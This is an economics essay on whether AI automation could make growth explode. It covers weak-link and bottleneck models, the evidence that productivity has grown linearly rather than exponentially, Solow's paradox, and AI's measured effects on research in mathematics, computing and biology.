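Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's idea to automation. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), the resulting model can combine nearly complete automation with limited growth. It also helps explain why growth and labour's share of income stayed fairly steady through decades of automation.

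### What automation did in the past

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much past growth came from automation. Their model divides production into tasks that people or machines can do, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Every task is essential, so they call the tasks "weak links". Productivity growth has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement rate of machines − improvement rate of people)

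The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and any other source of productivity. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, they put it at −0.1 percent a year or less. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and capital's share averaged 0.35. Together these figures give the observed growth of about 1.2 percent a year.

They then asked what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. The economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero instead of rising to 42 percent, because the automated tasks would have become so cheap that they made up very little of total spending. In this model, better machines sustain growth only if people keep finding new tasks for them.

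The weakest part of the study is its count of automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over in each decade. By this count, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If automation was actually half as fast, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points, and the result largely disappears.

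### What free software would add

The same model gives the gain from making some tasks infinitely productive while everything else stays as it is. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy and σ is the elasticity of substitution, then:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, this matches the last column of the Amdahl table, with shares of spending in place of shares of time.

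| Elasticity (σ) | Free software (2 percent of the economy) | Free cognitive work (a third of the economy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 percent more output | 19 percent more |
| 0.5 | 2 percent more | 50 percent more |
| 0.75 | 6 percent more | 238 percent more |

These numbers are surprisingly small at the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. But the calculation leaves the replaced workers idle. If they moved into the remaining tasks and were as useful there as the people and machines already doing them, free cognitive work would raise output by about 78 percent instead of 19. This would still be a finite, one-time gain.

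### Simulations of AI

Jones and Tonetti also simulated a future in which automation spreads through both production and research. New ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks and help produce more ideas. In one version, machines continue to improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have historically. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as they did in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people.

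| | AI continues past automation | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2 percent a year | 4.2 percent a year |
| Later growth | 2.5 percent by 2075 | nearly 10 percent by 2040 |
| Strength of the feedback loop | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Long-run result | growth settles near 19 percent a year | infinite income before 2060 |

The long-run results assume that the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. As with *k* earlier, growth explodes if the strength of the loop exceeds 1. In the historical version, the loop is so close to that threshold that growth takes centuries to reach its final rate, and incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent above the old trend.

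Small errors in estimating the loop strength matter a great deal near the threshold. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, long-run growth is 19 percent with a loop strength of 0.95 but 9 percent with a loop strength of 0.90.

If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth in both versions eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. But in the historical version, this path looks the same as the others for about 75 years, so steady growth today doesn't help much in judging whether some tasks will resist automation forever.

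Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), thinks even the faster version is too slow. In a later run of it, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, but Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then because automation will come sooner. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), traces much of the wider disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously each side takes weak links.

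### How fast the slow tasks disappear

Bottlenecks don't have to last. Under Amdahl's law, once the fast tasks take almost no time, overall speed is 1 divided by the share of slow tasks, so halving that share doubles the speed. If the share shrinks by a constant percentage each year, speed grows exponentially. If that percentage rises each year, speed grows faster than exponentially. But if 3 percent of the work can never speed up, the total gain stops at about 33-fold.

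The slowest step is the most valuable to improve, so it attracts money and effort. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genome became public in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December. That was still far quicker than the usual eight years of trials and review, because governments paid for factories before the results were in, companies overlapped stages of testing, and the virus spread fast enough for trials to produce results quickly. Some delays can't be shortened in these ways, since a trial that looks for side effects after five years has to run that long.

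Rising wages also push firms to automate. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, argue that if machines can do a job at any fixed cost, growing wages will eventually make them worth using. Suppose a robot that can do a nurse's work costs $200,000 a year and a nurse earns $50,000. If pay rises by 2 percent a year, the robot becomes cheaper after 70 years. If the robot's cost also falls by 5 percent a year, it becomes cheaper after about 20. The argument assumes that a machine could do the work at all, and the timing depends heavily on technical progress.

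Labour is not the only bottleneck. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points to land, natural resources and the slow pace of organisational and political change. Trammell and Korinek reply that natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income. If that share stayed at 5 percent after machines replaced all labour, steady growth could still be more than ten times as fast as before. But if resources were strong complements, their share would rise and they would eventually limit growth.

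Erdil and Besiroglu object that many bottleneck arguments lack numbers. A slow step alone doesn't show that growth can't accelerate, because its effect depends on how much of the work is slow and how quickly that share can fall. In some models, automation overcomes its bottlenecks. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), for example, data and machines reinforce each other until growth becomes explosive.

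Jones and Tonetti's count roughly measures how quickly slow tasks are disappearing. In private business, machines took over about 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year after 1950, and slightly less after 2000. At that rate, the share of tasks left to humans halves about every 35 years, which fits steady growth better than acceleration. In software, the rate rose substantially, but those data end in 2017, before AI could write much code.

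### Nordhaus's tests today

If machines were now removing the slow tasks much faster, Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity should start to show it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* continues three of the six tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It drops the elasticity of substitution and hidden productivity gains because current estimates are hard to get. It also drops the ratio of capital to output, which could rise early in a take-off and fall later as each machine produced more.

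The lab added other measures, such as interest rates and energy use, for a total of 12 indicators. In its 1 July 2026 results, two give strong evidence of a transformation, four give mild evidence and six are neutral. The lab found "no decisive evidence" overall. Growth in output, labour productivity and TFP all remain within their normal range.

The two strong results are for capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research. They resemble Nordhaus's two weakly positive results, but the lab compares recent values with what it would expect if each trend had gone flat in 2010. A share that keeps rising at its old pace can therefore count as strong evidence without accelerating.

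One of the new indicators measures how much of each dollar spent on electronics becomes income for capital instead of labour, counting every supplier along the way. At 100 percent, machines would be building more machines with no paid human work. The share has stayed flat or fallen slightly. Under Jones and Tonetti's model, that could be consistent with ongoing automation, because cheaper machines lower capital's share while newly automated tasks raise it. But the trend gives no sign that the computer industry is close to running without human labour.

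## Whether productivity has grown as one exponential

The fifth premise says that progress in all fields adds up to one exponential curve or something steeper. TFP is the usual measure of that sum, and most growth theory since the 1950s has assumed that it grows exponentially. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, tested the assumption and concluded that TFP grows along a straight line whose slope occasionally changes. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reached much the same result with more demanding statistics. (This is Callum Jones, not Charles or Benjamin.)

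### A straight line since 1947

With its 1947 level set to 1, American TFP has risen by about 0.025 a year, or 2.5 percent of its 1947 level. The table compares this linear growth with exponential growth of 2.5 percent a year.

| Year | TFP on the straight line | Growth on the line | TFP at a constant 2.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.00 | 2.5 percent | 1.00 |
| 1967 | 1.50 | 1.7 percent | 1.64 |
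| 1987 | 2.00 | 1.25 percent | 2.69 |
| 2007 | 2.50 | 1.0 percent | 4.40 |

If productivity rises by the same amount each year, a growth rate that starts at 2.5 percent falls to 1 percent after 60 years. Economists have long looked for the cause of America's productivity slowdown, but if growth was linear all along, the falling rate needs no separate cause.

Philippon fitted a line and an exponential to productivity data from 1947–1983 and used them to predict productivity in 1984–2019. Both fit the first period about equally well, but the line came close to the later data while the exponential ended up far too high. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence for either model.

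In *Additive Growth* (Marginal Revolution, 2022), the economist Tyler Cowen worried that the linear model fits total factor productivity (TFP) better than GDP. The model does predict a difference between the two, because better technology also makes it worthwhile to give each worker more machines. If capital receives 30 percent of income, output per hour rises in proportion to TFP to the power of 1.43, so doubling TFP raises output per hour 2.7-fold. Income rises by a larger amount each year, although its percentage growth rate still falls towards zero. With a constant population, American GDP in 2060 would be 1.6 times its 2020 level under the linear model and twice its 2020 level under the exponential model.

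Whether the trend is a straight line also depends on how economists express technology. They can treat it as making each worker more effective, which means raising TFP to that same power of 1.43. If TFP is linear, this second measure curves upwards. Philippon found that TFP was close to linear with the gains from schooling included, and that the second measure was about equally linear without them. The data are therefore stronger evidence against a constant growth rate than for an exact line.

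In the growth equation from earlier sections, linear productivity growth implies a β of 1 if research effort is constant. But American research effort has risen about 20-fold since the 1930s, so linear growth over that period implies a β well above 1.

### Weighing the two models

Callum Jones and colleagues gave the exponential model a better chance of fitting the data by letting the trend in each model drift. TFP rises each year by an amount *b* plus a random shock in the additive model, and by a percentage *g* plus a random shock in the exponential model. Both *b* and *g* can change a little from year to year, so a slowdown alone does not refute the exponential model.

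They used American data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out 1942–1946, and proceeded as follows:

1. For each year, they estimated the current trend from the data up to that year.
2. They calculated how likely each model made every possible level of TFP ten years later.
3. They scored each model by the logarithm of the probability density it had given to the actual level.
4. They added up the scores and used the difference to update the odds between the models.

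The analysis began with 90 percent of the weight on the exponential model. Under the standard formula, a difference of 3 in the total score would multiply the odds by 20, but noisy data can easily produce such a difference by chance, so the analysis counted only a quarter of the difference. Even so, the weight on the additive model rose from 10 percent to nearly 100 percent from the 1970s on, apart from a short dip in the 2000s.

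Data up to 1960 could not distinguish between the two models. Growth was slow before the First World War and the yearly gain jumped in the 1930s, which looks much like the upward bend of an exponential. The economist Robert Solow, who pioneered the measurement of TFP, had data only for 1909–1949 when he wrote in 1957. Those data hardly change the odds between the two models, so the exponential was a reasonable assumption at the time.

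Some of the additive model's advantage could come from the shocks instead of the trend. In percentage terms, yearly TFP growth varied about three times as much before the Second World War as after it, while the shocks stayed about the same size in absolute terms. An exponential model whose shocks grow with TFP scores worse because of this, even if its trend is right. But the additive model was also more accurate on simple forecasts that ignore the size of the shocks. Its typical ten-year error was 0.26, compared with 0.40 for the exponential model, on a scale where TFP in 1890 is 1. It also did better when the researchers let the size of the shocks change over time, and when they allowed the exponential model two changes of trend and the additive model only one.

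Professional forecasters seem to expect roughly linear growth too. A regular American survey has collected their ten-year forecasts since 1992, and these match the additive model much better than the exponential one. This is weaker evidence, since a forecaster who lowered the expected growth rate after each disappointing decade would make similar forecasts.

### Twenty-three countries

Philippon ran similar forecasts for 23 countries. The exponential model's ten-year errors were on average 30 to 60 percent larger than the additive model's, depending on the period and on how quickly the models updated their trends. The additive model was more accurate in every country.

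With the newer method and data from 1950 on, the additive model forecast total factor productivity (TFP) better than the exponential model in all but one country. The text of *Is Growth Additive?* gives the exception as Ireland, where multinational companies distort GDP, but the paper's list of forecast errors shows Greece instead. In the median country, the exponential model's error was about 1.8 times as large as the additive model's. Even in Taiwan, where TFP rose about fivefold between 1955 and 2017, growth was close to linear. The result for China is ambiguous because its TFP stagnated until about 1980 and then rose quickly.

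These results are weaker evidence about new technology than the number of countries suggests. Many countries spent the postwar decades adopting methods that others already used, so their growth would have slowed as they caught up, even if the technological frontier had advanced exponentially. Some countries also did not stay on a single linear trend. Measured in units of American TFP in 1947, the yearly gain in the euro area fell from 0.037 before 1990 to 0.016 afterwards, and Japan's fell from 0.029 to 0.012. The American gain rose slightly, from 0.023 to 0.027.

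### Breaks in the line

One straight line cannot describe productivity across all of modern history. American TFP rose by 0.017 a year between 1890 and 1933, from a starting level of 1. Extending that line backwards would put TFP at zero in 1831. The NBER version of *Is Growth Additive?*, by Jones and colleagues, therefore calls American growth "conditionally additive", meaning that, given the current trend, the next gain does not depend on how high TFP already is.

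A statistical test finds one break in the American data, at about 1933, when the yearly gain more than tripled. Philippon attributes this break to the large-scale use of electricity and the internal combustion engine, decades after their invention. For earlier centuries, he estimated TFP from British income per person and found breaks at around 1650 and 1830. The 1650 break is less certain because people may instead have started working longer hours, which his data don't measure.

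Percentage growth slowed after each break, but each new linear trend started at a higher rate than the previous one had. The first yearly gain was 0.35 percent of TFP after 1650, 0.82 percent after 1830 and 3.26 percent after 1930. Productivity can therefore grow linearly for a century at a time and still accelerate over several centuries.

Philippon suggests a model that combines linear and exponential growth. TFP normally rises by a constant amount each year, but every year there is a 0.5 to 1 percent chance that this amount changes to some fraction of the current TFP level. Since each new amount is proportional to TFP at the time, growth averaged over many of these changes is exponential. With a yearly chance of 0.75 percent and jumps of average historical size, the expected long-run growth rate is about 0.7 percent a year.

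Jason Crawford, who writes The Roots of Progress, finds the evidence for linear growth in the twentieth century compelling but considers the account of the breaks incomplete. By the best estimates, growth over the very long run is faster than exponential, so breaks should become larger or more frequent. A constant yearly chance of a break explains neither pattern. He also asks why computers have not caused a break, or whether they still will. Three breaks are too few to show whether the intervals between them are shrinking.

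The two models also differ on how much an early breakthrough is worth. Philippon calculates that if the boom of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier, American GDP would now be about twice as large under the exponential model and about 15 percent larger under the linear one. He finds the first figure implausible, but someone who believes that technology compounds might accept it.

### Computers in the productivity statistics

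American firms bought large numbers of computers in the 1970s and 1980s, yet productivity grew more slowly than it had before 1973. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* quotes Solow's 1987 remark: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this Solow's paradox.

Part of the explanation is that computers were still a small part of the economy. An input adds to growth roughly in proportion to its share of income. If computers earn 1 percent of income and their quantity grows by 20 percent a year, they add 0.2 percentage points to growth.

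The productivity gains from information technology arrived in the mid-1990s. In 2013, David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated how much information technology contributed to growth in American output per hour.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Contribution of information technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1995 | 1.6 percent | 0.8 points |
| 1995–2004 | 3.1 percent | 1.5 points |
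| 2004–2012 | 1.6 percent | 0.6 points |

Their estimate includes faster progress in making computers and the benefit of giving workers more of them. Economists call the second effect capital deepening, which Fortune (2026) compares to a construction worker trading a shovel for a mechanical excavator.

The revival in productivity growth is good evidence that computers can speed up a whole economy, since they account directly for about half of the rise. But it lasted only about nine years. After 2004, productivity growth fell back to its old rate, even though computing power kept growing exponentially. If the gains compounded across the economy, productivity growth should have stayed at the higher rate or risen further.

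### Productivity in the 2020s

The next table uses growth rates for private business outside farming from *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), a release by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). BLS removes the effect of a more educated and experienced workforce from TFP, while Philippon's line includes schooling, so the fourth column adds back roughly 0.3 points. Philippon's line for private business rises by 0.0276 a year, and the last column gives its growth rate at the middle of each period.

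| Period | Output per hour | TFP | TFP including workforce skills | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 percent | 0.9 percent | 1.2 percent | 1.2 percent |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7 percent | 1.3 percent | 1.6 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 percent | 0.6 percent | 0.9 percent | 1.0 percent |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2 percent | 1.0 percent | 1.3 percent | 0.9 percent |

Growth since 2019 has been faster than the line predicts, but the difference could easily be chance. Yearly TFP growth has typically varied by about 1.5 percentage points since World War II, so a six-year average is uncertain by about 0.6 points. It would take roughly nine years of data to establish that trend growth has risen by one point, and 36 years to establish a half-point rise.

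Policymakers face the same difficulty. Williams (2026) writes in *Productivity growth and the challenge of real-time policymaking* that recognising structural change as it happens is one of their most fundamental challenges. Axios (2026) asks whether the present resembles 1995, when a productivity surge had begun but few people had fully acknowledged it.

Total factor productivity (TFP) grew 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025. According to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour rose 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. It has grown 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, well above the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. In the third quarter, it grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020. BLS had first estimated 3.6 percent, which shows how uncertain one quarter's figure is.

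AI probably explains little of this improvement so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge that its effect on productivity across the economy is still small and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI. Parts of the economy do show signs of an effect. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that since generative AI arrived, productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, though the effects are not clear in aggregate data.

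### Why the gains might come late

Carollo and colleagues still expect AI to have large and lasting effects because it looks like a general-purpose technology. They define this as one that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to many related inventions. Such technologies can raise productivity growth for years, but the related inventions and new ways of working take time to develop.

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David explained Solow's paradox by comparing computers to the dynamo, or electric generator. American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still made up less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power capacity. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the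 work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?* cites evidence that manufacturers often lose productivity while they adjust to a new technology, and that those that persist make larger gains later. Plotted over time, their productivity forms a J-shaped curve.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a related effect in national statistics, the productivity J-curve. When a company pays its staff to reorganise their work around new software, statisticians count the hours as an input but do not count the new know-how as output. They therefore underestimate productivity while firms build up this know-how, and overestimate it later, when firms use it to produce more. After correcting for computer hardware and software, the researchers estimated that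 American TFP was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above at the end of 2017. The correction adds about 0.3 percentage points to yearly growth between those dates, less than half of the fall in TFP growth after 2007.

The argument from delays is plausible but hard to refute, since it can explain why gains are missing in almost any year. About 40 years passed between the first power stations and the surge in manufacturing productivity. About 25 years passed between the first microprocessor in 1971 and the productivity revival of 1995, which then faded. Even if gains do arrive late, they need not compound. On Philippon's account, electrification moved the United States onto a steeper straight line, and percentage growth then declined again.

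### What the statistics miss

Official figures may also miss much of the value computers provide, especially through free digital services. In a survey that Brynjolfsson and two colleagues published in 2019, the median American wanted about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year and about $8,400 to give up email.

Quality is hard to measure too. If a new phone costs the same as an old one but takes better pictures, statisticians have to estimate how much of an improvement that is. Lighting is an extreme case. Nordhaus calculated that conventional price indexes had overstated the rise in its price since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600, because they missed most of the improvement from candles to modern lamps.

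But the lighting example also shows that the statistics missed large gains long before computers. Measurement error can hide an acceleration only if the error has grown. Fortune's *The Productivity Paradox* (2015) concluded, after a discussion between the economists Larry Summers and Glenn Hubbard, that we under-measure the gains "probably by more than we did in the past".

Syverson tested that idea in 2017. He calculated that the slowdown after 2004 had cost the United States at least $2.7 trillion a year in output by 2015, far more than existing estimates of uncounted benefits from the internet. The slowdown had also affected dozens of countries, and its size in each was unrelated to how much information technology the country used or produced.

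The later survey gives much larger benefits. If every American adult valued search engines at $17,500 a year, the total would exceed $4 trillion. That figure can't be compared with missing GDP, because GDP counts what people pay for a product, not the most it is worth to them. People would also demand huge sums to give up running water or antibiotics. Unless economists value older inventions in the same way, the survey cannot show that progress has accelerated.

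### Acceleration over thousands of years

The evidence for acceleration is much stronger over millennia. World output took centuries to double before the Industrial Revolution and has recently doubled every 20 to 25 years, according to Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*.

The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation in 1993. If each person has the same small chance of a useful idea and everyone can use it, a population twice as large improves technology twice as fast. For most of history people lived near subsistence, so better technology led to more people instead of richer ones. The growth rate of the population, P, was then proportional to its size:

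dP/dt = c × P²

Here c is a constant. This is explosive growth, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last. The doubling times of world population after the year 0, given earlier, roughly fit this pattern.

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest. By about 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa together had 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03, and their technology ranked in the same order. This supports the theory, but the regions were few and also differed in climate and in the plants and animals suitable for farming.

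The economist Robin Hanson fitted the long record of world output with a series of exponentials in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). In his main model, output doubled about every 220,000 years under hunting and every 900 years under farming. Under industry, it tends towards doubling every six years, which is faster than the world economy has grown so far. Each new mode grew at least roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that another mode could begin within a century, with a doubling time of days.

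David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) again treated growth as a single accelerating process, but added random shocks. He fitted the model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, and in the median simulation output became infinite in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy may be unstable over the long run, rather than as a literal forecast. He noted that growth which uses up natural resources could end in collapse instead.

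In Roodman's model, acceleration is part of the growth process itself, while in Hanson's, growth is steady for long periods and speeds up only in rare transitions, somewhat like Philippon's breaks. The ancient data are too poor to show which is right. Population at least has a unit of measurement, unlike Kurzweil's milestones, but the US Census Bureau lists estimates of 1 to 10 million people for 10,000 BC, 170 to 400 million for the year 1, and 425 to 540 million for 1500. Given those ranges, yearly growth before the year 1 could have averaged anywhere from 0.03 to 0.06 percent. Between then and 1500, it could have risen to 0.08 percent or fallen almost to zero.

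Figures for ancient output are even less reliable, because researchers often calculate them by multiplying these population estimates by an assumed income per person near subsistence. Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that the data do not show smooth acceleration before the Industrial Revolution. One very large speed-up in the last few centuries is well documented, but it fits either account.

The feedback between population and ideas then ended, because families had fewer children as countries became richer, and extra output no longer produced a larger population. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had extrapolated the earlier accelerating growth and calculated that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Their formula gives about 27 billion people for 2020, when the actual population was about 7.8 billion. The growth rate of world population peaked at about 2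 percent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 percent.

In his Hear This Idea interview, Besiroglu argues that the same theory explains why growth stopped accelerating. Without the loop, output should grow at a similar rate to the population, and he thinks growth of about 3 percent in rich countries fits this. The match is loose, since those countries' populations grow by less than 1 percent a year. In his breakdown of American growth, Charles Jones showed that much of the difference comes from temporary gains, such as a rising share of people in research. Besiroglu expects the loop to return if AI can replace human workers, because output could then pay for more computers to run AI researchers.

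## What AI has done to the pace of research

AI has had little visible effect on national productivity so far, but it has changed research, by very different amounts in different fields. In mathematics, AI systems have solved problems that people had worked on for decades. In laboratory science, the measured gains are smaller and harder to interpret. In publishing, the clearest change is in the number of papers. AI companies give conflicting accounts of whether AI speeds up their own research.

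### Problems solved in mathematics

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether they allow a fluid that starts out smooth to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had found the answer, and that the equations can "blow up" in this way.

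OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company set groups of agents to work on several famous problems on 1 September. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them this solution and passed the most useful ideas between groups. The proof came about 88 hours after the start. Translating it for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and verifying it took another 17 hours.

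The speed came partly from the amount of work done. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have worked as many hours as 440 people do in a year. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars", which is far less than employing 440 mathematicians for a year would cost.

Other problems cost much less to solve. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published a month earlier, estimates that the text its model generated to find ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000, or $200 per problem. That figure covers the solutions themselves, so it may leave out failed attempts. People also helped prepare the manuscripts.

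On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9 percent yielded a result. Most had received only one prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error in one also invalidated two others that relied on it.

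These results are progress by mathematicians' own standards, since people had posed the problems long before AI could solve them. Mathematicians have also built on them. In May 2026, an OpenAI model refuted Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had expected the largest possible number to grow barely faster than *n*. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that the model found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows like *n* to the power of 1 + ε, with ε around 10^−38. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.

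It is less clear whether mathematics will keep accelerating. A new model can quickly solve the problems within its reach, but the 91 percent that remain are harder, at least for that model. The next model may solve many of them, but one burst of results isn't enough to tell whether future bursts will be larger.

The dispute over credit could also slow research. OpenAI began its search after hearing rumours that turned out to concern unpublished work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI says it never saw their work. Axios asks whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. If researchers decide they can't, they may stop using tools that would speed up their work.

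### Why proofs may be a special case

Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules, so people only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. AI agents can therefore make thousands of attempts and discard the failures without taking up an expert's time. Developers can also train models by rewarding them for each proof that passes.

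Without such checks, reading would soon become the bottleneck. At a week per manuscript, one expert would need about 14 years to check all 722 of OpenAI's manuscripts. The Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November 2026 that about 45 percent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. People still have to read the rest closely.

Mathematicians also don't have to grow cells, build instruments or follow patients for years. Theoretical computer science shares these advantages. Practical software shares some of them, because a test can quickly show whether a program runs faster. In most other sciences, a computer can generate a hypothesis in seconds, but testing it requires an experiment.

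### Whether the results improve computing

Mathematics can be part of a feedback loop only if some of its new results improve the tools of research. The most promising candidate is a new way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Engineers and scientists use the transform for sound, medical images and simulations. Since the 1960s, the standard method has taken about *n* × log(*n*) steps for *n* data points.

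Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* describes AI-generated algorithms, published by OpenAI in October 2026, that compute the Fourier transform and multiply large numbers in very slightly fewer steps. In November, OpenAI proved that the minimum for the Fourier transform is about *n* × √log(*n*) operations in the standard mathematical model of such calculations, according to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026).

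For a million data points, log(*n*) is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, which suggests a speed-up of more than four times. But these formulas leave out constant factors. If the new method needed ten times as much work for each step in the formula, it would be slower than the old one until *n* passed 2^100, or about 10^30 data points, far more than any computer can store. OpenAI also proved that no method in this model can do better than *n* × √log(*n*), up to a constant factor, so further research in the model cannot improve the formula again.

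Less famous results have already improved computing. In May 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes changes to a program and automatic tests select the best ones. It found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also sped up an important calculation in training Google's Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent.

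This is a closed loop, since an AI model made its successors cheaper to train. But the measured gain is small, and the loop would sustain itself only if a 1 percent saving led to new models that found at least another 1 percent. Engineers also have a limited number of inefficient calculations to fix.

### Biology and chemistry

The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) studied the effect of the protein model AlphaFold2 on later research by comparing its users with other researchers in structural biology. Users submitted over 40 percent more new protein structures from experiments, and these tended to be less similar to known structures. Their work was also about twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles.

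AlphaFold2 therefore seems to have helped experimenters rather than replaced them, perhaps because a predicted shape makes laboratory measurements easier to interpret. The unusual structures suggest that it did more than increase the number of structures solved. But laboratories that adopt a new tool early may already be more ambitious than others, which would make its effect look larger than it is. The study also doesn't show that new medicines arrive faster.

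AI can both predict the shapes of existing proteins and design new ones. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models had designed proteins meant to attach to five chosen targets. Specialised models helped supply sequences and select candidates. About 11 percent of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*. In 2023, the specialised program RFdiffusion reached about 19 percent on a different set of five targets.

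The two rates are not directly comparable, but they are not evidence that protein design has become more reliable. The advance is that a general-purpose model can now do much of a specialist's work. An 11 percent success rate is still very useful, because a laboratory that tests 100 designs can expect about 11 to bind. At the rates common before 2023, which were well under 1 percent, it would have had to test thousands to find as many. But a protein that binds its target is only a drug candidate, and must still be shown to be safe and effective in people.

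The early record of AI-designed drugs in people is mixed. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase I trials, which mainly test safety, and 21 had succeeded, well above the industry average. In phase II, where companies first test whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about average. With so few drugs, both rates are very uncertain. If they hold up, AI makes better molecules but doesn't yet make companies much better at choosing biological targets.

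In materials science, Google DeepMind announced in 2023 that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable, which it compared to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri (2024) examined a sample of the stable ones and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. GNoME greatly increased the number of candidates, but chemists still had to find out which they could make and use.

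The most widely quoted estimate for materials research is unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) reported that AI had helped scientists at a large company discover 44 percent more materials. In 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the author had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the data.

Randomised trials give better evidence about cause and effect, but few exist for laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices a series of tasks in a real laboratory. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models and the internet completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who could use only the internet.

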